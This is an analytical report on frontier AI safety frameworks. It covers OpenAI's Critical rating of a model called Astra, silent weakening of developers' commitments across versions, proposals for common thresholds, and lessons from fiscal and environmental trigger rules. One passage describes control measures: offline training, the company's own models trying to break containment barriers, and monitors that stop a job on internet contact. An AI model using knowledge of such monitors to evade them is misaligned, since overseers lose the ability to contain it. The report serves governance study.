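During the second pause, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

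Requiring a safety case for every training run would reverse the default. Under the Preparedness Framework, training continues until someone concludes that a model has reached Critical, so doubt about whether it has can be a reason to continue, whereas under the new requirement doubt would be a reason to stop. The protection would still depend on who judged the safety case, because a company that wants to continue can write an optimistic one.

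In November OpenAI described how it now handles models during research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI trains frontier models without an internet connection and has teams of its strongest models try to break through the barriers. If monitors detect that a model has reached the internet, they alert security staff and stop the job automatically. A central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

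The automatic stop is better protected than the halt rule. Software detects any contact with the internet and stops the job, so nobody has to decide in the middle of an important project whether stopping is worth it. Stopping one job is also much less disruptive than stopping the development of a model, so OpenAI has less reason to interfere with the automatic stop.

### Who was reading the tests?

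Shortly before the first pause, OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess its models for catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, and that the company described this as streamlining ahead of selling shares to the public. OpenAI denied the report. A spokesperson told The Next Web that the team still existed and that the leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

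*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both sides agree senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. They disagree about whether this amounts to disbanding the team. Constantin's original article argued that no single team now saw the whole picture. OpenAI replied that the leaders share one boss, which partly answers that objection.

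The 2023 framework made a dedicated Preparedness team responsible for testing models, forecasting risks and sending a monthly report to OpenAI's leaders and board. The 2025 version did not assign the team a role by name, so OpenAI could reorganise it without amending the framework. About a week after the reorganisation, the company announced its first possible Critical rating, which counts against the suspicion that it had removed the people most likely to report bad news.

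### Did the trigger work?

The case that it did rests mainly on how OpenAI acted on the rating. OpenAI declared that Astra had reached a level no earlier model had, even though this invited scrutiny before a planned share sale. It applied its strictest security to Astra, monitored every use of the model with tools, delayed parts of its development and release, and withheld its most dangerous abilities from most customers. The rating was a matter of judgement, so OpenAI could have called Astra a strong High model and avoided much of this.

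The case against OpenAI's response is that it never halted all development of Astra and had published no Critical standard that outsiders could have used to judge when a halt should end. It announced a revision of the framework 11 days after the trigger had probably fired. When it finally confirmed the rating, it published the requirements and its own verdict together. The 2023 version of the framework would have called for an independent audit of the test results, but in August 2026 OpenAI promised only to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities.

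The threshold worked better than the action attached to it. The Critical rating led to real and expensive precautions, but OpenAI chose them after seeing what Astra could do, and they replaced the one response it had promised in advance. OpenAI redefined the required action, though more responsibly than letting failing thrifts count imaginary capital, because it added protections that the framework had never specified. A complete halt might also have stopped work on the safeguards themselves. The 2023 version of the framework avoided that problem by exempting development that made a model safer.

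Nobody can yet compare the old rule with its replacement because, as of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework. The latest public version appears to be from April 2025. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit California and EU law, but OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

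The framework's halt rule also covers AI that improves itself. A model reaches Critical in this area if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it helps OpenAI make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI gives the example of cutting the step between its earlier models o1 and o3 to four weeks. The framework again requires a halt until OpenAI has specified Critical safeguards, and again does not specify any. If OpenAI specifies them before a model comes close to the threshold, outsiders will be able to check its next decision against them.

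## How AI developers' frameworks change from version to version

OpenAI's 2025 framework weakened its commitment to outside audits, but its change log does not mention this. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often this happens across the industry, counting a change as silent if the developer's own account of the revision does not identify it.

### Tracing 710 commitments

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks and any explanations the developers had published for their revisions. Seven had released more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, meaning statements that the developer will do, intends to do or may do something.

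A change to a commitment is material if it alters what the commitment covers, when it applies, who acts, how firm it is, what the developer discloses or what consequence follows. New commitments are also material, but rewording at the same strength is not. For each material change, Zhu asked what someone would learn from the developer's account alone.

- *Announced:* the account identifies the change and its direction.
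- *Partially announced:* the account names the commitment, or the type of commitment, but not what happened to it.
- *Silent:* the account does not identify the change even in general terms.

Microsoft only partly announced one change to its framework. It had promised to discuss improvements to the framework every six months, and in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. In its change log, Microsoft described this as "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", without mentioning that the reviews would be less frequent.

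If a revision has A announced changes, P partially announced and S silent, there are two ways to calculate its silent revision rate:

strict rate = (S + P) / (A + P + S)

lenient rate = S / (A + P + S)

Google DeepMind made 32 material changes when it revised its Frontier Safety Framework from version 2.0 to version 3.0 in September 2025. Its announcement fully identified 8 of them, partially identified 11 and missed 13. The strict rate, which counts partially identified changes as missed, is (13 + 11)/32, or 75%. The lenient rate, which does not, is 13/32, or 41%.

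The table gives Zhu's results for every developer. "Weakened" includes commitments that the developer removed or moved to another document.

| Revision | Weakened | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
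| Google DeepMind, February to September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 to 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions, 2025 to 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Across the eight revisions that came with an account, 64% of material changes were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. Long accounts could still be incomplete. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about its 2026 revision, but two-thirds of the changes were silent on the strict reading. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave out less, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

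These rates leave out changes that a developer made without issuing a new version. In March 2025 Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its framework with an altered text but kept the version number. The original covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones available, but the replacement covered only models that exceeded them.

### How a threshold loses its number

Google DeepMind's 2025 revision also changed its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, a model crossed the threshold if it "can or has been used" to accelerate development so that progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0 requires that the model "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Google DeepMind said in its announcement it had "sharpened" its definitions.

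Suppose some measure of AI progress rose by 10 points a year from 2020 to 2024, then by 16 points a year, and now rises by 22. Under the old wording, the threshold has clearly fired, because 22 is more than twice 10. Under the new wording, the company could compare 22 with the more recent 16 and argue that a 38% increase is not substantial. Each year of faster progress also becomes part of the historical rate, which makes the next acceleration look smaller.

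Under Zhu's coding rules, dropping an example such as the "2x" is not material if the underlying rule stays the same. But Google DeepMind also removed the fixed baseline years and the word "can". A model that could double the pace of research now crosses the threshold only after someone has used it to speed up research, so the company has less lead time.

xAI has removed numbers as well. Until June 2026, it would deploy a model only if the model was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. That was a lax standard, but an outsider could check it. xAI replaced it with a general promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of security.

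An earlier xAI change came closer to redefining a threshold after it fired. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded those for cybersecurity. The final framework came out in August without them. xAI may not have considered itself bound by a draft, and the timing doesn't prove that Grok 4's results caused the change. But xAI published no explanation for this or any other revision, so outsiders have little besides the timing to judge by.

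### Weaker promises and new ones

About 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Including the 173 new commitments lowers that share to about 48% of all material changes. These counts don't show whether the new commitments make up for the loosening of old ones.

Meta's 2026 revision added 57 commitments and strengthened slightly more than it weakened. But it weakened the commitment on what Meta would do with a high-risk model, changing the required action from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This change matters more than most of the additions, although Meta still requires strong evidence that the safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta stated the change plainly in its change log.

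Strengthenings also outnumbered weakenings 10 to 6 in Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision and 3 to 1 in a small xAI revision of December 2025. Google DeepMind's revision had the lowest strict rate, at 48%. Even so, the company fully identified eight of the ten strengthenings in its account, but none of the six weakenings.

Most other accounts showed the same pattern. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Only Anthropic's first revision went against this pattern, with 45% of weakenings and 60% of strengthenings silent.

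### How reliable are the figures?

One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 rows individually, spot-checked the rest, had the model repeat the coding three times and re-examined every row where any run disagreed. No other person coded the documents independently. The additional coders were also Claude models, and Anthropic's own framework accounted for 165 of the 392 changes behind the rates. Nothing in the study indicates that the models favoured Anthropic, and Zhu has published the data so others can check.

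The coders agreed easily on whether a change was material, but less easily on whether the developer had announced it. On the second question, two other Claude models had agreement scores with Zhu of 0.59 and 0.60 on a sample of 50 commitments, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The re-examination and a later review cut the lenient rate from 53% to 30%, but the strict rate only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to quote, provided readers know that it includes changes the developer partly disclosed.

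The rates also depend on how finely the coder divides the text. Suppose a developer weakens three commitments in one section and announces only one of them. Two of the three changes are silent if each commitment is counted separately, but none are if the whole section counts as one change. When Zhu counted by section, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The gap between weakenings and strengthenings is also less certain than it looks. Zhu reports that a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time, but that calculation treats every change as independent. A company writes one account of each revision, so changes in the same revision tend to get the same treatment. A rougher test counts revisions instead. If direction made no difference, at least seven of the eight would lean towards silent weakenings about 3.5% of the time. That is still suggestive, though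 some of the revisions contained only two or four strengthenings.

On the lenient reading the gap almost disappears, with developers leaving 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings out of their accounts. The gap arose mainly because they were vaguer about the weakenings they did mention, as Microsoft was about its reviews.

### Two explanations for the silence

Zhu compares two explanations from the study of organisations. The first is structural secrecy, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan used to explain NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In a specialised organisation, each group sees its own part of the work and nobody sees how small departures from the rules add up. For example, a security team might drop two promises while rewriting its section, and the person writing the change log might summarise the rewrite as "updated security standards".

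This would explain why so many accounts describe a revision by theme and omit the details, but not why they describe changes that weaken a framework more vaguely than changes that strengthen it.

The second explanation, decoupling, suggests why a developer might describe new safeguards carefully and say less about the ones it has loosened. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations often maintain a formal structure for outsiders to see, while their actual work follows other rules. An organisation that depends on its appearance has a reason to present its safeguards this way.

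Decoupling can happen without anyone intending to deceive. Zhu suggests that the people who write change logs may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures, perhaps because they designed them. Anthropic's record also fits poorly with a policy of hiding bad news. In 2026 it explained at length why it was dropping its promise to pause, but its account of the 2024 revision had not mentioned that it was softening the same promise. Published documents can show what a developer left out, but finding out why would take internal drafts or testimony from the people who wrote them.

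### Promises that are hard to break

A developer can also make a commitment vague enough that it never needs to revise it. Stelling and colleagues, at the research organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, and the median was 18%. A framework that combined the best parts of all twelve would have scored 54%, so much stronger commitments already exist somewhere in the industry. (SaferAI had helped to write the third-placed framework, from the Emirati company G42.)

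METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues scored no developer above 50% on its commitment to halt. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions and usually left the final choice to the company's leaders.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind weakened its commitment to update safety cases. Version 2.0 of its framework said that the company's safety case "will be updated" through further testing and revised threat models. Version 3.0 said that safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary", so the company could leave one unchanged without breaking its commitment. The same revision replaced the names of three internal safety and compliance councils with "appropriate governance function", which makes it harder to know who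 should have acted.

Some developers also set their thresholds relative to competitors' models. Under the version of Meta's framework that Stelling and colleagues scored, a model crossed the threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a particular threat. Once a competitor releases a model that enables the same threat, Meta's model may never cross the threshold. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 lets the company consider how much its model adds to the risk that competitors' models already pose.

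Such rules can weaken without anyone editing them. Suppose every company will accept a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. If that model has a risk of 1, the first company goes to 1.1, the next to 1.21, and after eight releases the accepted level has more than doubled. Zhu's method would give a count of zero, because no company has changed its rule or taken a large step.

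The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, defends this approach by arguing that a careful company could fall behind careless ones. Anthropic defended dropping its pause in much the same way. But a rule that adjusts to competitors protects the public least when those competitors are careless, which is when the public most needs protection.

### The July 2026 index

In July 2026, the US public radio station WBUR reported in *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) that leading AI companies had "quietly backed away" from some safety protocols. The report covered the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on their safety practices. Seven outside experts reviewed evidence gathered up to 3 June for the index.

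According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause if their models approached dangerous thresholds. The reviewers gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C-. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

Developers disclosed the best-known changes, so WBUR's word "quietly" doesn't fit them. Anthropic publicly defended ending its pause commitment, and Meta listed its new rule for high-risk models in a change log. Zhu's results suggest that readers are likely to miss the smaller changes that accompany such decisions.

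Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. The grades average the reviewers' personal judgements, and the institute keeps individual marks confidential. It also took its framework indicators and some of its evidence from SaferAI, so its low grades are only partly independent of Stelling and colleagues' low scores.

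### A common minimum

If each developer writes its own thresholds, outsiders have trouble telling which company is more careful, or whether a revision has made one less careful than the others. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes common minimum thresholds and a shared way of measuring them. Any company could still set stricter thresholds.

OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks depends on what a model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model would add harm "at severe scale", so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Google DeepMind's. Anthropic never set a threshold for cyberattacks in its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped them from the policy in February 2026, though it covers them in a separate compliance document.

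Anterola and colleagues would convert such wording into expected harm per year. For each type of attack, this is

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose criminals attempt a certain kind of attack 1,000 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the number of attempts to 3,000 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm becomes $120 million, so the model adds $100 million. The added harm would be lower if the developer gave access only to vetted users, and probably higher if anyone could download the model's weights.

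The formula is simple, but its inputs are very uncertain. The paper's starting estimate for worldwide damage from cybercrime is $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The authors chose many of the other values for illustration. A company that wanted to avoid a threshold could dispute any of them, much as a bank can dispute a forecast of its loan losses. For biological weapons, the paper concludes that the evidence is too thin to set a number.

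One proposal for automated AI research is to measure the past rate of AI progress and check whether a new model breaks the trend. This would restore the kind of fixed comparison that Google DeepMind removed in 2025. Developers would first have to agree on how to measure progress and which years to use as the baseline.

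## When changing a fired trigger is justified

Even if AI developers agree on a baseline for measuring progress, they may discover two years later that they chose the wrong one. They would then have to decide whether to act on a rule they no longer believe in. Byron Shire's councillors, the EU's finance ministers and Anthropic's leaders all faced a similar choice. Each group had something to gain from loosening its rule, which is a reason to check their arguments but doesn't show they were wrong.

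### The case against rigid triggers

People write a trigger when they know least about the problem. A council that has watched its beach for 20 years knows more about it than the council that first picked the trigger distance from the dune. People also can't list all the exceptions in advance. In *Why Do Institutions Matter?* (2003), Susanne Lohmann, a political scientist who studies central banks, gives German reunification and the Asian currency crisis as examples of events that no rule-writer could have planned for. She adds that people's models of the economy regularly turn out to be wrong.

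An indicator is only a stand-in for the harm, and the link between the two can change. Residents care about the distance to the escarpment only because it helps predict whether their house will fall into the sea. Similarly, the amount of debt a government can safely carry depends on interest rates and growth, so a debt limit that was prudent in one decade may be far too high in the next. In *Fiscal Guardrails against Rising Debt and Looming Spending Pressures*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Acalin, Alonso and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend reviewing such limits every four to five years, but warn that more frequent changes would damage the rules' credibility.

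The strongest objection to rigid triggers is that managers following an adaptive plan are supposed to learn as they go. Williams and Brown (2018), in *Double-Loop Learning in Adaptive Management*, distinguish learning how a natural system works from learning about the elements of the decision itself. A river manager who counts trout may learn how trout respond to low water, but may also learn that trout were the wrong thing to count. A rigid trigger lets the manager act on the first finding but not on the second.

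In practice, however, agencies have often used learning as a reason to keep their options open. Nie and Schultz (2011), in *Decision-making Triggers in Adaptive Management*, found that agencies managing US federal lands and wildlife tended to prioritize flexibility and discretion. Nie and Schultz describe a trigger as a "pre-negotiated commitment", so the other parties to the negotiation may have given something up to get it. One compromise is to have the trigger require a review of the plan instead of a fixed action, but a review may change nothing. The Colorado River's new 1,010-foot trigger has the same weakness because it requires only consultation.

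### Putting a price on an override

Economists have studied the choice between credibility and flexibility mainly in central banking. A government is tempted to allow extra inflation because inflation can briefly raise employment. The government can resist by handing monetary policy to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does, but that banker will do too little in a severe recession.

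Lohmann proposed a solution in 1992. The government lets the central banker act independently but can override the banker if it accepts a penalty. The penalty is large enough to deter an override in normal times but not in a deep recession. The banker knows this, and in a deep recession gives way just enough to avoid an override. Mihov and Sibert (2002) explain in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees* that, in the model, this arrangement works better than either a banker who shares the public's preferences or a stricter one whom nobody can override.

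The worked example from the beginning of this report shows how to find the right price. Stopping costs C, continuing brings a harm H with probability p, and the decision-maker gives later harm only b = 0.3 of its proper weight. Stopping is the right choice when

pH > C,

but a decision-maker who faces an override penalty F will stop when

b × pH + F > C.

The two conditions agree for every value of p if F = (1 − b)C. With b = 0.3 and C = 10, the penalty F should be 0.7 × 10 = 7.

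| Situation | Continuing, as the decision-maker sees it | Stopping | Decision | Is it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are as expected (p = 0.2) | 6 + 7 = 13 | 10 | Stop | Yes, expected harm is 20 |
| New evidence lowers the danger (p = 0.05) | 1.5 + 7 = 8.5 | 10 | Override | Yes, expected harm is 5 |
| Competition makes stopping more expensive (p = 0.2) | 6 + 7 = 13 | 18 | Override | No, expected harm is 20 |

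A penalty of 7 therefore lets the decision-maker respond to good news without giving in to temptation, as long as the stopping cost stays at 10. When competition raises that cost to 18, the right penalty is 12.6. If the penalty stays at 7, the decision-maker will stop only when the chance of harm is above about 37%, even though stopping is worthwhile above 18%.

A penalty can also become too large. If the stopping cost falls to 4, a penalty of 7 makes the decision-maker stop even when new evidence shows there is no danger.

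Institutions that set a penalty in calm times should therefore fix a formula rather than a sum, such as 70% of the stopping cost when the trigger fires. EU deficit fines are a percentage of GDP, so they grow with the economy but not with the difficulty of cutting a budget in a recession. A formula requires someone to measure the stopping cost, and the decision-maker usually knows it best. Using the same figure to judge the case for an override and to set the penalty would discourage a company from exaggerating the cost, because a higher figure would also raise the penalty.

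Nobody can measure b, either. If the decision-maker in the example gives later harm a weight of only 0.1, continuing seems to cost 2 + 7 = 9, and the penalty fails even at the original stopping cost. Mihov and Sibert make a similar objection to Lohmann's model, which assumes that the government can precisely choose both the override's cost and the banker's preferences. They add that real escape clauses are vague. For example, the UK Treasury can instruct the Bank of England in "extreme economic circumstances", and a government facing an election might readily decide that its circumstances qualify.

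### Who pays, and what people expect

The calculation above assumes that the penalty hurts only the decision-maker. Suppose the penalty is instead a market panic in which the public also loses 7. When p is 0.05, an override then loses the public 12 (5 in expected harm and 7 from the panic), so stopping, which loses the public 10, would have been better. The economist Maurice Obstfeld gives the example of a suitable penalty as a cut in the policymaker's salary, with the savings going to the government budget. But his 1991 paper, *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, showed that even a penalty of the right size and kind can fail.

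In Obstfeld's model, a government promises a fixed exchange rate and suffers a political penalty if it devalues. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages to protect themselves, unemployment rises, and devaluing becomes worth the penalty. In one example, the same penalty leads to a devaluation about 13% of the time if people trust the government and about 45% of the time if they don't, and the latter outcome is worse than having no escape clause.

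The same thing could happen with the houses on the dune. If owners expect enforcement and build movable houses, stopping costs 10, and a penalty of 7 is enough. If they expect an override and build in brick, stopping costs 18, and the council overrides. A penalty of 12.6 would prevent this, but it would also stop the council from overriding when the houses are movable and new evidence shows that the sea is no threat. A penalty high enough to work when the public doubts enforcement can therefore be too high to allow a justified override.

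Most real penalties are limited and hurt the public too. Economists look for the best rule in that case by starting from a simpler problem. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) considers people who expect to learn something useful about their needs but also to be tempted to overspend. Their best plan always includes a minimum level of saving. For a government, the equivalent is often a deficit limit, below which it can choose freely.

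Halac and Yared (2022), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion under Limited Enforcement*, study fiscal limits that society can't fully enforce. Under fairly general assumptions, the best rule is still a limit, with the largest available penalty for any breach. Smaller, graduated penalties would harm the public while deterring fewer breaches. If penalties hurt only the government, however, graduated ones could produce the ideal result, as in the worked example. When penalties are weak and emergencies rare, a strict limit that governments sometimes breach is better than one so loose that they never do. A breach therefore doesn't prove that the rule was bad or that the government was wrong to break it.

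The model also implies that weaker penalties call for looser limits and still lead to more breaches. The EU's decision in 2024 to reduce its fines did not necessarily weaken deterrence, though, because governments respond to the penalty they expect. A fine of 0.2% of GDP that ministers would impose one time in 20 deters less than a fine of 0.05% that they would impose one time in three.

### Checking the reason for an override

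An institution can check the reasons for overrides instead of charging for them. *Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) describes a rule that lets a manager spend freely up to a limit and exceed it only after an audit confirms the need. If audits are cheap enough, this is the best available rule. It also restrains managers who never request an audit, because they can't get more money by pretending to have an emergency.

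Germany narrowed its escape clause in 2010. The old clause covered any "distortion of the macroeconomic equilibrium", while the new one covers natural disasters and unusual emergencies outside the government's control. Parliament must approve its use, along with a plan for reducing the accumulated excess. Parliamentary approval is a weaker check than an audit, since a government usually has a majority in parliament, but the narrower wording makes it easier for opponents to dispute whether an event qualifies.

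Some evidence suggests that written clauses work better than improvised exceptions. *Fiscal rules, escape clauses, and credit markets*, a study of 56 countries from 1985 to 2015, found that during financial crises, legal escape clauses reduced the fall in bank lending and lowered government borrowing costs. Deviations without a legal basis did not have these benefits. Countries that write careful clauses may also be better governed in other ways, so the clauses may explain only part of the difference.

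Ending an exception is harder. Acalin and colleagues found that many clauses specify what activates them but not how long they last, and that suspensions often continue for three or four years after the shock has passed. Two-thirds of countries with fiscal rules have revised them since the pandemic, often without complying any better.

### Telling learning from erosion

Outsiders can't see how much weight a decision-maker gives to later harm, so they have to judge a change by its circumstances. Five tests can help, although each can mislead.

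#### Did the proposal come before the reading?

People who propose a change before the reading is taken are less likely to know whether it will benefit them. The Environment Agency scheduled its review of the Thames plan years ahead, whereas IndyMac chose the size of its backdated contribution after seeing its capital ratio.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause commitment is a harder case. It came before any model had triggered a pause, so it would be acceptable if only timing mattered. But the company's leaders could already see that a pause might soon be required. Whether the people proposing a change can predict the result that would fire the trigger therefore matters more than whether that result has arrived.

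The test can also be too harsh, because a late change may be based on an old objection. Pasinetti criticised the EU's single deficit figure five years before ministers suspended the procedure against France and Germany. Outsiders should check when someone first made the argument as well as when the decision-makers accepted it.

#### Could the same reasoning have tightened the rule?

The Thames review passes this test because some of its findings supported loosening the rule and others supported tightening it. Someone looking for an excuse will usually accept only evidence for loosening the rule.

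Suppose, though, that Byron Shire had replaced its single measurement of the escarpment with a five-year average. This would be a sensible way to deal with storms, and it could either delay the trigger or keep it in force after the sand returned. If the last five yearly distances were 55, 55, 54, 54 and, after a storm, 48 metres, the average would be 53.2 and the 50-metre trigger would no longer fire. Even if the sand never returned, the average would take another three years to fall below 50. The method is neutral in the long run, but adopting it just after a storm delays action. The council could avoid this by acting on the current reading and using the average for later ones.

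#### Who gains, and who decides?

California gained most when the Bureau of Reclamation adjusted its reading of Lake Mead in 2022, but California didn't make the decision, and the Bureau had a fair reason for it. Loosening a rule nearly always helps the people it burdens, so a test that rejected every change with a beneficiary would reject almost all of them.

It is more useful to ask what the decision-maker gains, including benefits other than money. The Bureau avoided a fight with the Lower Basin, and the thrift supervisors' lenient accounting protected their careers. When a decision-maker gains from a change, outsiders should want evidence from another source, though the gain doesn't show that the change is wrong.

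#### Does the change serve the original purpose?

OpenAI kept developing Astra under tighter controls instead of halting all work on it. The monitoring and restricted access may have served the halt rule's purpose well if the rule was meant to prevent severe harm, but not if it was also meant to ensure that OpenAI specified its Critical safeguards before continuing. A company can nearly always pass this test by describing the rule's purpose broadly enough, so outsiders should judge the change by the most specific purpose the company stated when it adopted the rule.

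Even then, time inconsistency can lead a decision-maker to conclude honestly, once the trigger has fired, that a substitute would do just as well. The test also leaves out the fact that breaking a rule once makes it easier to ignore the next time. Chile's government breached its fiscal rule in 2009, and the next administration went on ignoring it, according to Halac and Yared.

#### Can outsiders check the reason?

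Lohmann argues that an institution can bind the people who created it only if some audience will notice a breach and punish it. Voters can remove a government but rarely follow complicated excuses, and the specialists who can judge those excuses are too few to decide an election. Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, regularly missed the money-supply targets it announced each year, but explained the misses to specialists and kept its reputation.

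The EU's shift from deficits to public spending shows a problem with this test. Anyone can see that Belgium's deficit is above 3% of GDP, but few people can check its adjusted spending against the Council's ceiling. A strict version of the test would therefore favour the deficit, although spending is a better indicator in other ways. It should be enough that qualified people with no stake in the result can check the reason for a change, as long as someone who can punish a change made for a bad reason listens to them.

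### When the tests disagree

If the tests give mixed results, an open override is usually better than a redefinition because it applies once and leaves the rule in place for the next reading, while a redefinition lasts until someone changes it back. If overriding carries a penalty, outsiders can also infer something about how likely the decision-maker thinks harm is. In the worked example, with a stopping cost of 10 and a penalty of 7, only a decision-maker who believes the chance of harm is below 10% will override. Outsiders can't infer this from a redefinition that carries no penalty.

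Lohmann compares such an arrangement to a *Sollbruchstelle*, a part that engineers design to break under strain so that the rest of the machine survives. The part has to be cheap to replace. After an override, the institution can still amend the trigger if the evidence withstands scrutiny, preferably before anyone can predict the next reading.

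## Ways to protect a trigger

Decision-makers will override a trigger openly only if the quieter ways to avoid it are harder to use. IndyMac's supervisor let the bank improve its reported capital after the fact, Byron Shire set no deadline for moving a house at Belongil, and Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before having to meet it. Each of these problems needs a different fix. Better measurement would have done little at Belongil, for example, because the council already knew how close the sea was.

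### An independent reading

The usual way to protect an indicator is to have someone else measure it. Chile's budget rule bases its spending limit on what the government would earn if the economy and the price of copper, the country's main export, were at their long-run levels. A finance minister who wanted to spend more could predict a higher copper price, so panels of outside experts supply the estimates. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel 2011) found that official forecasts in 33 countries tended to be too optimistic and that Chile had avoided this bias. Chile's government still breached its rule in 2009, because the panels had no power over spending.

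An outside auditor is less independent when the company under audit chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of the results measured again. The other factories kept hiring their own auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. The assigned auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and their factories cut their pollution. The drawback is that a regulator or industry body has to run the fund and the checks, since few companies will willingly give up their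 choice of auditor.

Outsiders already test many AI models, but companies don't have to do anything about the results. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, universities and testing organisations, and identified 1,120 findings about leading models. Of these, 211 described a possible hazard of a kind that developers' own safety frameworks recognise. They classed 179 findings as significant risks, and for 154 of those (86%) they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had published and linked to the finding.

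Companies may have fixed some of these problems without saying so, or without crediting the people who found them, so they probably ignored a smaller share than it appears. Governments did little to make up for the companies' inaction. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, and only one case involved binding action.

US transport safety has a partial remedy. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't order changes. However, the law requires the Department of Transportation to answer each recommendation the board sends it within 90 days, and to give reasons if it refuses. An AI developer under the same duty could still reject a finding, but outsiders would know that it had and why.

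### An action that nobody has to choose

In *NRDC v. Kempthorne* (2007), a US federal court rejected a plan whose triggers did not guarantee any protective action. The plan was meant to protect the delta smelt, a fish that lives only in the estuary inland from San Francisco Bay, where government pumps that send water south to farms and cities can suck it in. In 2005 the Fish and Wildlife Service concluded that the pumping would not threaten the species' survival, relying partly on the plan's triggers. When a trigger fired, a group of biologists would meet and might recommend changes to the pumping. A team of managers from the water and wildlife agencies then decided whether to make those changes, but the plan did not require them to act.

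Judge Oliver Wanger accepted that the agencies could adapt their plans as they learned. But the managers were free to refuse every recommendation, so the Fish and Wildlife Service could not rely on this process when it decided that the fish would be safe. In December 2007 the judge limited pumping until the agency could write a new plan.

The same criticism applies to the Colorado River's consultation-only trigger at 1,010 feet. But outsiders can make the argument that won in *Kempthorne* only if a law protects something specific, as the Endangered Species Act protects the delta smelt, and lets them sue. Lawsuits are also slow, and *Kempthorne* took more than two years to limit the pumps. Even a binding action may be too weak or too late. The main autumn survey found no delta smelt from 2018 to 2023.

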